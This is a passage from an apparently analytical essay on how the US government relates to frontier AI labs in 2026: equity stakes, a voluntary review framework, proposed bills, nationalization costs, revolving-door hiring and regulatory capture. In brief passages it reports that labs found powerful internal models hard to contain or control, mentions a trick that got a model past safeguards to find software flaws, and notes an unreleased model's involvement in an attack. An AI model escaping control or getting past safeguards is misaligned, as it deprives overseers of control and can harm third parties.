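It is hard to judge how well the framework meets the government's needs. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, said the public can't check the quality of the benchmarks or see which organizations helped shape the rules. A lab could submit a weaker version of its model, or none at all, and outsiders would not know.

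### Public stakes in the companies

The government also discussed owning part of the labs. In early July 2026, Trump planned to meet the heads of leading AI companies about a government investment. He said it would "create almost a partnership with the American public" (BBC, quoted in Masnick 2026, *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism*). Talks the month before had produced no decision. According to eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*, OpenAI favored the idea, but Microsoft and Meta had reportedly shown little interest.

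Sam Altman says his proposed 5% government stake in OpenAI would let Americans share in AI's profits. The Council on Foreign Relations discussion *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* raised the possibility that he also wants to befriend Trump or win government contracts. If so, the stake would partly be another informal tie, with the company giving away shares instead of a board seat.

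Whether a stake brings control depends on its terms. A second R Street analysis argues that even a minority stake gives a government strong control over a company when politicians are willing to use it. Its clearest example is Renault, where the French government spent about $1.3 billion in April 2015 to raise its share from 15% to almost 20%. The government then used its votes to defeat a board-backed resolution that would have kept one vote per share, instead of the double votes that French law would otherwise give long-term shareholders such as the state.

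Intel is a counterexample. The US government converted $8.9 billion of grants and other funding into 9.9% of the company, but according to the LPE Project, a site on law and political economy, it agreed to vote for management's proposals and board candidates. Semafor notes that this promise has exceptions. On similar terms, the French government would probably have had to vote with Renault's board. A 5% stake in an OpenAI worth $1 trillion would be worth $50 billion, but under Intel's conditions the government couldn't use it to delay a model.

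Senator Sanders's 50% plan goes much further. His American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would cover every "systemically important" company in the industry, from AI developers to chipmakers, according to Wu's *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (2026). The shares would carry votes, so with exactly half of them the government could block any decision that needs a majority but couldn't pass one alone. In Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, Schneier and Nathan Sanders share the senator's fear that a few technology oligarchs will gain too much power but reject his remedy.

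The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, objects that the government has never taken direct stakes in an industry's dominant firms, and that doing so could protect them from competitors. Supporters of informal ties could use this objection, since having a retired general on a company's board doesn't give the Treasury a financial interest in its share price. But the talks were mostly about money, which informal ties can't provide.

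### Agreement about aims and disagreement about facts

There is good reason to expect the interests of labs and the government to stay aligned. A lab loses if spies steal its model or criminals use it to cause a disaster, and the losses grow as models improve. Labs also sometimes ask for the government to have more power over them than it has now. After the Fable 5 directive, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) repeated the company's view that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided the process is fair, transparent and set out in law.

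But shared aims did not prevent that directive. In the weeks before Fable's launch, Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards. On June 12, Anthropic received a letter that gave no specific details of the danger. Anthropic believed the concern was over a trick that got Fable to find a few minor software flaws. It said the flaws were already known and that other public models could find them too.

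Neither side wanted criminals to use Fable for hacking, but they disagreed about whether one narrow trick made such hacking much more likely. Informal ties should help most in a disagreement like this, because a trusted go-between can take the evidence to the right official before anyone signs a letter. Nobody seems to have done so in time, even though Anthropic had a council of former officials. Before the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions, Anthropic agreed to extra safeguards that send some cybersecurity questions to a weaker model.

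The government may have been right about the danger, though it never published its evidence. If it was right, the case still counts against informal ties, because weeks of cooperative testing had missed the problem and a legal order got it fixed.

### Models that labs keep to themselves

A larger difficulty appeared in November, when Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies hold models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and that they had found these models hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models, and staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

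Early access under the June order depends on a planned release. Suppose a lab finishes a model on January 1, uses it for its own research and plans to share it with partners on October 1. The government would get access at the start of September, after the lab had been using the model for eight months. If the lab never released it, the government might never see it. A developer may consult the NSA about a model in development but doesn't have to, and officials reportedly asked for models close to launch.

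Nolan notes that earlier proposals for governing AI often had this blind spot. It is serious because a model can do damage before it is released. For example, an unreleased OpenAI model was involved in the attack on Hugging Face.

The Axios report doesn't prove that the labs' interests have already diverged from the government's. An employee who is afraid to release a model agrees with a cautious official, and a lab that holds the model back does what that official would ask. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, which is close to what a worried regulator would say.

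Still, a lab and the government can agree about releasing a model but disagree about its internal use. A lab that keeps a model to itself gives up revenue from customers, but it can still use the model to speed up its research, and it avoids outside scrutiny. This leaves officials with the least information about the models they most want to understand. A director sympathetic to the government could tell the rest of the board that officials ought to hear about such a model, but if the board disagreed, he would have to keep it secret.

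The government and a lab could also disagree because the lab wants to go slower. Anthropic told Axios that it may slow down or hold back. Cheng and Katzke assumed in 2024 that the United States would not choose to slow frontier AI unless rivals such as China agreed to do the same. An administration that thinks it is in a race might want a lab to train a model that the lab's own researchers consider too dangerous, and existing law gives the administration no clear way to compel the lab to do so. Someone who wanted nationalization for the sake of speed would find this a strong argument, and the only obvious remedy that informal ties offer is persuasion.

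The claim that labs and the government will continue to share interests therefore looks doubtful as a general rule. It is most plausible for preventing theft and least plausible for what a lab does with a model before anyone outside the lab has seen it.

### Ties with legal powers behind them

A supporter of ties can concede all this and reply that the government has legal powers in reserve, but that reply changes the argument. The invented lab that grants 10% of unwelcome requests with ties alone grants 60% with legal powers alone and 80% with both. Someone who says that ties work when "backed by" unused powers is relying on the 80%, most of which comes from the powers. The ties then help as a complement to formal control, not as a substitute for it.

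Events in the summer of 2026 fit this description better than they fit the idea that informal ties replace formal control. The June order did not authorize licensing, but it left every agency's existing legal authority intact. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used its authority against Anthropic. The companies that went to the White House in August to discuss a voluntary framework had all seen this happen, so their agreement isn't evidence of what they would have done without the threat.

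A legal analysis on Mondaq suggests that taking part in the framework could be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that stays out risks damage to its reputation and closer national-security scrutiny. R Street's Adam Thierer told Nolan that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. Fear can't fully explain why companies take part, since Anthropic had tested Fable with the government before the directive. But if Thierer is even partly right, the framework is a poor example of what friendly relations can achieve.

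Thierer's objection also shows that opponents of nationalization don't all want the same alternative. In his earlier R Street essay, he warned that under any form of nationalization, politicians would choose winners and companies would compete for favor instead of customers. Hidden pressure on a well-connected lab has much the same effect. Instead of nationalization, he favors taxes and regulations that apply to everyone, which are very different from a system of ties backed by threats.

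The government's powers have gaps. SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* explains that pre-release review is voluntary because no statute allows the government to require it. Congress could change that by making review a condition of government contracts or export approvals. The government also has less leverage once a lab has learned exactly what a power can do. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the Fable directive was the first known use of export controls of its kind. Labs could only guess before June how far such an order might reach, but now they can build citizenship checks before the next one.

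### The bills that would add binding powers

By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026). The proposals, none of which has become law, would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones.

The revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least demanding in that it sets no binding federal safety standards. Trahan told Nolan that oversight of AI belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned," rather than in the national-security agencies. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which is the licensing that Trump's order disclaims.

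The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, goes furthest. It would make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm other people, and would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they would be better placed than anyone under the voluntary framework to learn about a model that a lab never plans to release. However, most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in about July 2028, well into the period when Aschenbrenner expects a government project.

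| Measure | What the government would gain | Can a lab refuse? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| June executive order | Up to 30 days' early access to models that are very good at hacking | Yes | Signed |
| August review framework | A procedure for reviewing those models | Yes | Agreed with the companies; unpublished in August |
| OpenAI's 5% offer | Part of the profits, and control only if the terms allow it | Yes | Proposed |
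| Sovereign Wealth Fund Act | Half of each major AI company | No | Not law |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals | A regulator that can block dangerous models | No | Not law |

The government can't require anything in the first three rows of the table, and Congress hasn't enacted anything in the last two. A strong regulator would considerably weaken the case for nationalization, because it could stop a release without owning the company. It would also reduce the need for informal ties. An official who can refuse a license doesn't need a friend on the board, though one might still help him understand what he is licensing.

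Nationalization is itself one of the government powers behind these informal ties. Claw Times reports that lawyers for the biggest AI companies are paying attention to talk of it. If the prospect of a takeover makes labs more cooperative, then the argument that informal ties are enough relies partly on a threat the government would never need to carry out. This is consistent, but labs have to believe the threat. If they became convinced that the government would never take over a lab, the government would lose some of the cooperation that made a takeover seem unnecessary.

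### What a takeover would cost

The Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property, so it couldn't give the owners just "$20 and bus fare," as Ackerman's subtitle advises. OpenAI and Anthropic each filed in June to go public, amid talk of trillion-dollar valuations. Schneier and Nathan Sanders put the research budget that Congress manages at about $200 billion a year, so buying one lab for $1 trillion would cost as much as five years of that budget. They propose waiting for the companies to fail, which would avoid much of this expense.

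However, the purchase price overstates the loss, because the public would own a valuable lab afterwards. Suppose the government pays $1 trillion for a lab worth that much, and a third of the researchers then leave. If the lab is now worth $600 billion, the takeover has destroyed $400 billion in value, and the public owns the remaining $600 billion.

Staff are therefore the more serious problem. The government can seize a lab's computers and model weights, but it can't make researchers stay. Much of what they know about training a model is tacit, meaning nobody has written it down and perhaps nobody could. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the blogger jhallard treats tacit knowledge and the labs' fragility as central to the question. Schneier and Nathan Sanders would match pay to civil service levels and let unhappy employees leave. That might be bearable after a crash, when few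 companies could offer more, but in a boom a competitor could hire the whole team within a week.

Public ownership doesn't require civil-service pay. The US government owns the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, but a contractor runs it and employs the staff. The government could own an AI lab's models and data centers on similar terms, keep salaries high and lose fewer people. It would then save less money, and voters might object to spending public money on some of the highest salaries in the country.

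The evidence that state ownership slows technical work is mixed. R Street points to Germany, where the partly state-owned Deutsche Telekom protected its old copper network while other European countries built faster broadband. It also blames political interference for the troubles of the Airbus A380, which fell more than two years behind schedule while France and Germany argued over whose workers should lose their jobs. But Airbus became Boeing's only real rival, as R Street acknowledges, and Boeing, which had no government owner, delivered its 787 airliner more than three years late. These few selected cases can't show that public ownership caused the problems. They do suggest that governments find it hard to leave a company alone once they own part of it, and frontier AI changes much faster than telephone networks or aircraft.

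Cheng and Katzke rely heavily on such obstacles when they argue that a full takeover is unlikely. A reader of their essay objected that the obstacles would matter much less to a government that was truly frightened of superintelligence. This seems right, since the United States spent enormous sums on the atomic bomb without asking whether it was good value. Cost is a weak protection against nationalization in the circumstances where nationalization is most likely.

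The value of a takeover depends on how much danger it would remove. Suppose that with informal ties and legal powers there is a 3% chance each year of a disaster costing $10 trillion, and that a takeover would reduce the chance to 1%. It would then prevent an average loss of $200 billion a year and make up for the $400 billion it destroyed in two years. If it reduced the chance only to 2.8%, it would prevent an average loss of $20 billion a year, and making up for the $400 billion would take 20 years.

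Nobody knows these probabilities, and public ownership might not reduce the risk at all. In 2015 the government discovered that hackers had stolen records from its background checks on more than 21 million people. A supporter of informal ties therefore only has to show that the government would be no better at guarding the models, not that informal ties make the labs safe.

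## Whether the ties weaken independence between government and labs

Ties too weak to direct a lab could still undermine arm's-length independence in three ways. Officials could become lenient towards the lab and, for example, test its models less strictly than a competitor's. The lab could become afraid to disagree with officials or refuse their requests, because doing so might risk the rest of its business. The public might also be unable to see who decided what, and voters and courts can't correct a decision they don't know about.

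One part of independence can fail while another survives. Anthropic kept its freedom to refuse in February 2026, though the consequences for the company were serious. But if Judge Lin was right that the government punished it for its public criticism, officials did not judge Anthropic on the merits. The public could follow most of that dispute because it went to court. The companies agreed to the unpublished review framework of August 2026, and nobody has shown that officials treated any of them unfairly under it, but outsiders can't check.

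### What each tie puts at risk

When a former official joins a lab's board, the main risk is that the government will judge the lab less impartially. Serving officials may trust the lab too much because they trust him, or go easy on it because they want a similar job one day. He might also make the lab less willing to refuse requests from his old agency, which is the more plausible version of Snowden's complaint about Nakasone.

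Clearances put more pressure on a lab than Reserve commissions do, because an engineer whose job depends on a clearance has a reason not to annoy the officials who can withdraw it. A Reserve commission mostly benefits the company. An executive who holds one can bring the company's outlook into the Army, and the conflict-of-interest rules cover his advice on specific contracts better than his general advice.

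| Tie | Government's judgment | Lab's freedom to refuse | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former official on a board or council | High risk | Some risk | His appointment, but not his conversations |
| Cleared staff | Low risk | High risk, especially for individual employees | Almost nothing |
| Executive in the Army Reserve | High risk | Low risk | His name, but not his tasks or finances |

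An agency that depends on a lab's product can also lose its freedom to judge that lab, even without personal ties. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, reported that defense leaders had realized how indispensable Anthropic was and what they risked if they lost access. An official in that position would hesitate to fail the company's next model in a safety test, whoever sat on its board. This makes the effect of personal ties hard to isolate, because the labs with the best connections also tend to have the models that agencies most want.

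### How many former officials work for contractors and AI companies

Defense contractors have hired former officials for decades. GAO's *Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2021) gives the most careful count, based on matching tax data with Pentagon records of everyone who left between 2014 and 2019. In 2019, 14 large contractors employed 1,718 of these people who had been senior officials or had worked in acquisition, which buys the Pentagon's weapons and services. Only 102 had been generals, admirals or senior civilians. The rest had held less senior acquisition jobs, such as managing programs or awarding contracts.

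These numbers show that such hiring is common, but GAO did not measure whether it changed any decisions. The contract figures suggest no simple relationship between how many former officials a company employed and the value of its contracts. Raytheon employed 315 of the former officials and had $7.5 billion in Pentagon contracts in 2019, while Lockheed Martin employed 253 and had $13.4 billion. Atlantic Diving Supply, which sells commercial goods, employed ten or fewer and had $3.1 billion. Weapons manufacturers may employ more former officials because they need more people who understand weapons.

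The companies did not know how many former officials they employed. Ten contractors reported a total of 816 to GAO, which used its own method and found 1,149 at the same companies. Some said their personnel systems could not easily identify former Pentagon staff.

Nobody has made a comparable count for AI labs. The closest is Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026), which listed 98 former senior Biden administration officials who had joined the AI industry by August. The group's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) put 22 of them at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic and 9 at Meta. Some work on national security. Katrina Mulligan, a former Pentagon official, runs OpenAI's national-security partnerships with the government, and Tarun Chhabra, formerly of the National Security Council, went to Anthropic. As employees,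 they probably deal with agencies far more often than a part-time director like Nakasone.

The Revolving Door Project campaigns against such hiring, and it defines the AI industry broadly, including chipmakers and venture capital firms. It gives no comparison with other industries. It also leaves out people from the Trump administration, such as Driscoll, although they are the ones with friends in office now. The group worries that the Biden officials will return to power in a future Democratic administration and regulate their former employers.

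### What companies pay for when they hire from government

A company may hire a former official for his expertise or for his friendships. Hiring for friendships gives more reason to worry about the government's judgment than hiring for expertise, which may leave that judgment unaffected.

*Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) separates the value of a lobbyist's connections from the value of his knowledge by studying lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When the senator leaves office, the lobbyist loses a connection but still knows as much about Congress. The lobbyists' revenue fell by 24% on average. The drop was immediate and lasting, and it was larger if the senator had been more senior. A passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010) adds that revenue also dropped in a small group of cases where the senator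 left unexpectedly, so the lobbyists are unlikely to have been winding down already.

A lobbyist who brought in $500,000 a year would lose $120,000 of it when the senator he once worked for left office. Clients were evidently paying that much for access to one person. The other $380,000 could reflect expertise or other friendships. The study doesn't show that the senators gave the clients what they wanted, and its findings about Senate aides may not apply to generals. But it gives a reason to doubt any lab that claims to have hired a former official purely for his knowledge.

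Research on government lawyers suggests the opposite. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014; journal version 2015) traced the careers of 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that polices American stock markets. They had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007, and about 31% of them later left for private law firms. If those who left had gone easy on companies to please future employers, their cases should have ended more mildly.

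On average, SEC lawyers who later left for private law firms were not more lenient than those who did not. In cases that ended in damages, they won more money. The difference was clearest for lawyers who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. Compared with joining a typical firm, joining one at the 75th percentile for such work was associated with 28% higher damages, and with an increase of about 7% in the likelihood of criminal proceedings and of charges against the chief executive. deHaan and colleagues interpret this as lawyers demonstrating their skill, because firms that defend companies against the SEC want to hire people who were formidable opponents. They also found that a smaller group of lawyers who had come to the SEC from private firms were neither harsher nor more lenient than their colleagues.

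However, the exceptions in the study resemble the situation of AI labs. On some measures, enforcement was weaker when the SEC lawyers who later joined specialist firms worked in Washington, close to senior officials, or when those firms already employed many former SEC staff. The study also could not detect favors granted before a case was brought, because the SEC does not publish the cases it decides not to bring. *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) called the research on whether the revolving door had weakened the SEC inconclusive.

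The SEC result probably transfers poorly to national security. A trial lawyer's victories are public, so toughness helps him find a better job. When a Pentagon official insists on stricter terms for a classified model, there is no public record of it, and a future employer may know only whether he was pleasant to deal with.

### Capture and how to prove it

Critics of such ties usually warn of capture. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) call for a stricter use of the term because most people who claim capture make little effort to prove what caused it. Their definition, quoted in Wallach's review of the book, requires that regulation repeatedly or consistently shift from the public interest towards the industry's, and that the industry intended this shift and acted to bring it about.

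To prove capture, a critic must first say what the public interest required, specifically enough that evidence could contradict the claim. The critic must then show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry tried to cause this change and plausibly succeeded. Companies liking a policy does not prove capture, since a good policy may also suit them.

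Companies can influence officials through social ties as well as through bribes and job offers. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2013) argues that bankers also won over their regulators socially. According to ProMarket, Kwak identified three mechanisms: regulators tend to adopt the views of people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status, and people they know. A retired four-star general at an AI lab could benefit from all three when talking to a serving colonel.

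Cultural capture is very hard to prove. Kwak wrote in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013) that he had struggled to distinguish it from ordinary ideology. An official who opposes licensing AI models may have absorbed that view from friends in the industry or held it since college. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), Kwak conceded that regulators always have several reasons for a decision and that data on their social lives is hard to find.

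Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture also requires intent, which makes capture harder still to show. If OpenAI appointed Nakasone only because he understands foreign hackers, and officials then trusted the company too much, that would not meet the definition, even though the public would be no better off than if OpenAI had planned it.

Officials can also defer to companies because the companies know more. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that regulatory capture can happen without corruption, since regulators find it hard not to rely on the expertise of the firms they oversee. This problem is severe in AI, where a few companies hold much of the relevant knowledge, and keeping former generals off their boards would not solve it.

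A shared background does not always make officials friendly to a lab. Emil Michael spent much of his career in Silicon Valley, yet Lazarus (2026) describes him as the Pentagon's most aggressive public opponent of Anthropic. Michael accused Amodei of having a "God complex". An official with friends in an industry may still be hard on one company in it, perhaps because his friends work for its competitors.

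### What is missing in the case of AI labs

OpenAI's Pentagon agreement is an obvious candidate for a claim of capture because OpenAI had stronger personal ties than Anthropic, but no public evidence connects Nakasone or Weil to the Pentagon's attempt to exclude Anthropic. A critic could still argue that the attempt was against the public interest. Under government purchasing law, agencies should generally buy what serves them best after fair competition, which is a fair standard of the public interest, and the Pentagon tried to exclude a good supplier very broadly. This argument would not show that OpenAI's ties caused the decision.

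The broader claim that the labs' connections produced the weak, voluntary rules of 2026 lacks even a standard to test it against. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that researchers take the public interest from the laws Congress has passed, but Congress has not legislated what a frontier lab must do before it releases a model. The administration's opposition to licensing on principle could also explain the rules. Companies did try to influence policy. According to the Revolving Door Project, Anthropic spent about $5.1 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, including payments to outside firms, and OpenAI spent about $2.9 million. Anthropic spent more and was treated worse, so money did not simply buy favor. Even if lobbying had changed policy, that would be little evidence about the effect of retired officials on boards.

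Academic work on AI companies has not closed this gap. In 2024 Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about how the industry might capture AI policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting and seven mentioned cultural capture through status. Their answers are informed opinions about how capture could happen rather than findings about particular decisions. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examines a more visible form of influence, the written comments that people and companies send to regulators. Informal contact, such as a phone call from a former colleague, is harder to study because it usually leaves no record that researchers can read.

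A convincing study would need data on who spoke to whom before a decision, and on what officials had recommended before the conversation. It could use the method of Blanes i Vidal and colleagues to test whether an agency treats a lab differently after a well-connected director leaves. However, there are only a handful of frontier labs, and such departures are rare. Weil's departure from OpenAI in April 2026 would be one case, but the Mythos announcement and the Fable directive came in the same months, and either could have had a larger effect.

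Capture at AI labs therefore remains unproven. Since the conversations that would reveal it are private, the lack of evidence is only weak reassurance.

### Where persuasion becomes coercion

The government can also use friendly contacts to put pressure on a lab. The U.S. Supreme Court's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024) limits this. Maria Vullo ran the New York agency that regulates insurers and banks. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, alleged that she met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's of London in February 2018, two weeks after a mass shooting at a Florida school, and told them her agency was less interested in pursuing technical insurance violations unrelated to the NRA if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. Lloyd's agreed, and Vullo later sent insurers and banks official letters encouraging them to review their relationships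 with the NRA.

The case was at an early stage, so the justices had to assume these allegations were true. They held unanimously that Vullo could criticize the NRA and try to persuade companies to leave it, but could not use her office to punish or suppress its views. Her words would be coercive if a company could reasonably understand them, in context, as a threat of government action against it. The Court treated an offer of leniency the same way.

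Lower courts often consider four factors: the official's wording and tone, whether she has regulatory power over the recipient, whether the recipient felt threatened, and whether she mentioned consequences. A Congressional Research Service summary lists several of these. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately about the limits of such a test, according to SCOTUSblog. The NRA's victory was also incomplete, because in 2025 the appeals court ruled that Vullo was immune from damages on the grounds that the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

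The ruling also covers pressure applied through business partners. In a passage quoted in The Daily Signal's *Guns, Germs, and Speech*, Justice Sonia Sotomayor noted that intermediaries are often "less invested in the speaker's message" and so less willing to take risks for it. For example, a lab's cloud provider might give in to an official who wanted the lab to stop criticizing him, even if the lab would have fought.

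However, many of the government's requests to labs don't concern speech, which is what *Vullo* protects. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reported an open threat in October 2026. A lab would have a strong case if Michael used export controls to make it stop criticizing the Pentagon. But if he used them to make it delay a model, it would first have to persuade a court that releasing the model was speech, or find another law that he had broken.

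Pressure through a friend is also much harder to discover than what Vullo allegedly did. Her letters were official documents, and an insurance broker's chairman phoned the NRA to say that his company would cut ties to avoid losing its license. By contrast, a Commerce Department official could have dinner with a retired general who sits on a lab's board and remark that the lab's export license might move faster if the lab stopped attacking the administration's AI bill. The next morning, the general might advise the chief executive to be more diplomatic, without mentioning the dinner, and the company might then withdraw an article it had planned to publish.

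A court that knew all this might well find coercion. But the general has no regulatory power, the chief executive heard only a director's advice, and nobody wrote anything down. The lab doesn't know it has a legal claim. The general may not know either, if he took the remark as a friendly hint. Even if the chief executive found out, he would have to decide whether to sue the department still considering his license.

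### What distance would cost

Defenders of these ties are right that separating government from the labs has drawbacks. GAO noted that contractors gain former officials' knowledge and skills, and that the Pentagon communicates better with the companies. Labs need warnings about foreign spies, and someone who has worked on both sides can often tell which warnings matter. Government needs people who can test a frontier model, and most people with that skill learned it at a lab or could easily get a job at one.

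Strict separation would make experts harder to recruit. deHaan and colleagues warn that if the SEC closed its revolving door, it would probably have to pay more or hire weaker lawyers. The gap between government and private pay could be much larger in AI. If a government tester earns $180,000 and a lab would pay $1 million, a two-year ban on working for any lab would cost the tester up to $1.64 million. A good engineer might reasonably decide never to join the government. Removing Collin Burns, formerly of Anthropic, may have protected the Commerce Department from one bias, but it also deprived the department of an expert.

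A lack of contact can also make officials' decisions worse. An official who never talks to a lab has to rely on its press releases, its competitors and its critics, each of which may mislead him in a different direction. The better remedies let officials and labs talk but make it harder for anyone to use those conversations for private advantage.

### What each remedy protects

| Remedy | Government's judgment | Lab's freedom to refuse | Public's view | Main weakness |
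|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Some protection | Little | Strong protection | Shows jobs and investments, not conversations |
| Cooling-off period | Strong while it lasts | None | None | Discourages recruits |
| Recusal | Strong | Little | Little | Agencies can grant exceptions |
| Written requests | Some | Strong | Strong if someone publishes them | Officials can phone instead |

Disclosure can reveal conflicts that outsiders would otherwise miss. Public financial records showed that Michael had made up to $24 million by selling shares in xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, according to International Business Times UK's *Who is Emil Michael?*. His holding had been worth about $1 million when he took office. The Pentagon says he followed the rules, and the records don't show that the shares influenced him, but reporters and members of Congress can now ask whether they did. They can't question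 the executives in Detachment 201 on the same basis, because those executives' disclosures are confidential. Publishing those forms would be an easy improvement. Labs could also publish a list of the former security officials they employ, although GAO's experience with contractors suggests that someone should check it.

Cooling-off periods stop former officials from using recent connections. One rule bars certain officials who handled a contract worth more than $10 million from taking pay from that contractor for a year, including as a director or consultant. Other rules often permit help behind the scenes. Under the general criminal law, for example, a former official who managed a lab's contract may advise the lab on how to deal with his old office, provided he doesn't contact it himself or share nonpublic information. The 2017 lobbying law temporarily bars former senior Pentagon officials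 from giving this kind of help.

Enforcement of these rules is limited. GAO found that the Pentagon's inspector general did not track how many people were accused of breaking them, and that only a handful of violations by former Pentagon staff had become public in a decade. In a 2017 case, a Pentagon product manager working on a large cloud-computing contract concealed his job talks with Amazon. The inspector general referred him for prosecution, but the Justice Department declined to prosecute. On GAO's recommendation, the Pentagon agreed to consider requiring contractors to confirm that their employees obey the 2017 lobbying law.

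Recusal protects the government's judgment more precisely than a ban on jobs, because an official can still work on everything else. But exceptions can weaken that protection. Michigan Public (2025) reported that David Sacks received ethics waivers to advise Trump on AI while he and his firm kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI. Sacks had sold some holdings, including shares in Amazon, Meta and xAI. Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers." An agency that grants a waiver could at least publish its reasons and the matters the waiver covers.

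These measures do little to help a lab that wants to refuse an official's request. Requiring officials to put significant requests in writing would help more. Each request would have to include the official's name, what he wants and whether the lab is legally obliged to comply. In the dinner example, the official would be unlikely to put in writing that he was offering a faster license in return for silence. If he still went through the general, the chief executive could ask for a written request and treat the failure to provide one as a warning.

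Such a rule would not guarantee that the public learned anything about the requests. The NSA's request letters to telephone companies after 2001 stayed secret at the time. For classified requests to AI labs, agencies could send copies to the congressional intelligence committees and publish the number made each year. Emergencies would need an exception that lets an official phone first and write within, say, two days. An official could still raise a request privately with a friend at a lab, but he would be breaking the rule, and the friend would have a good reason to tell him to write to the company instead.
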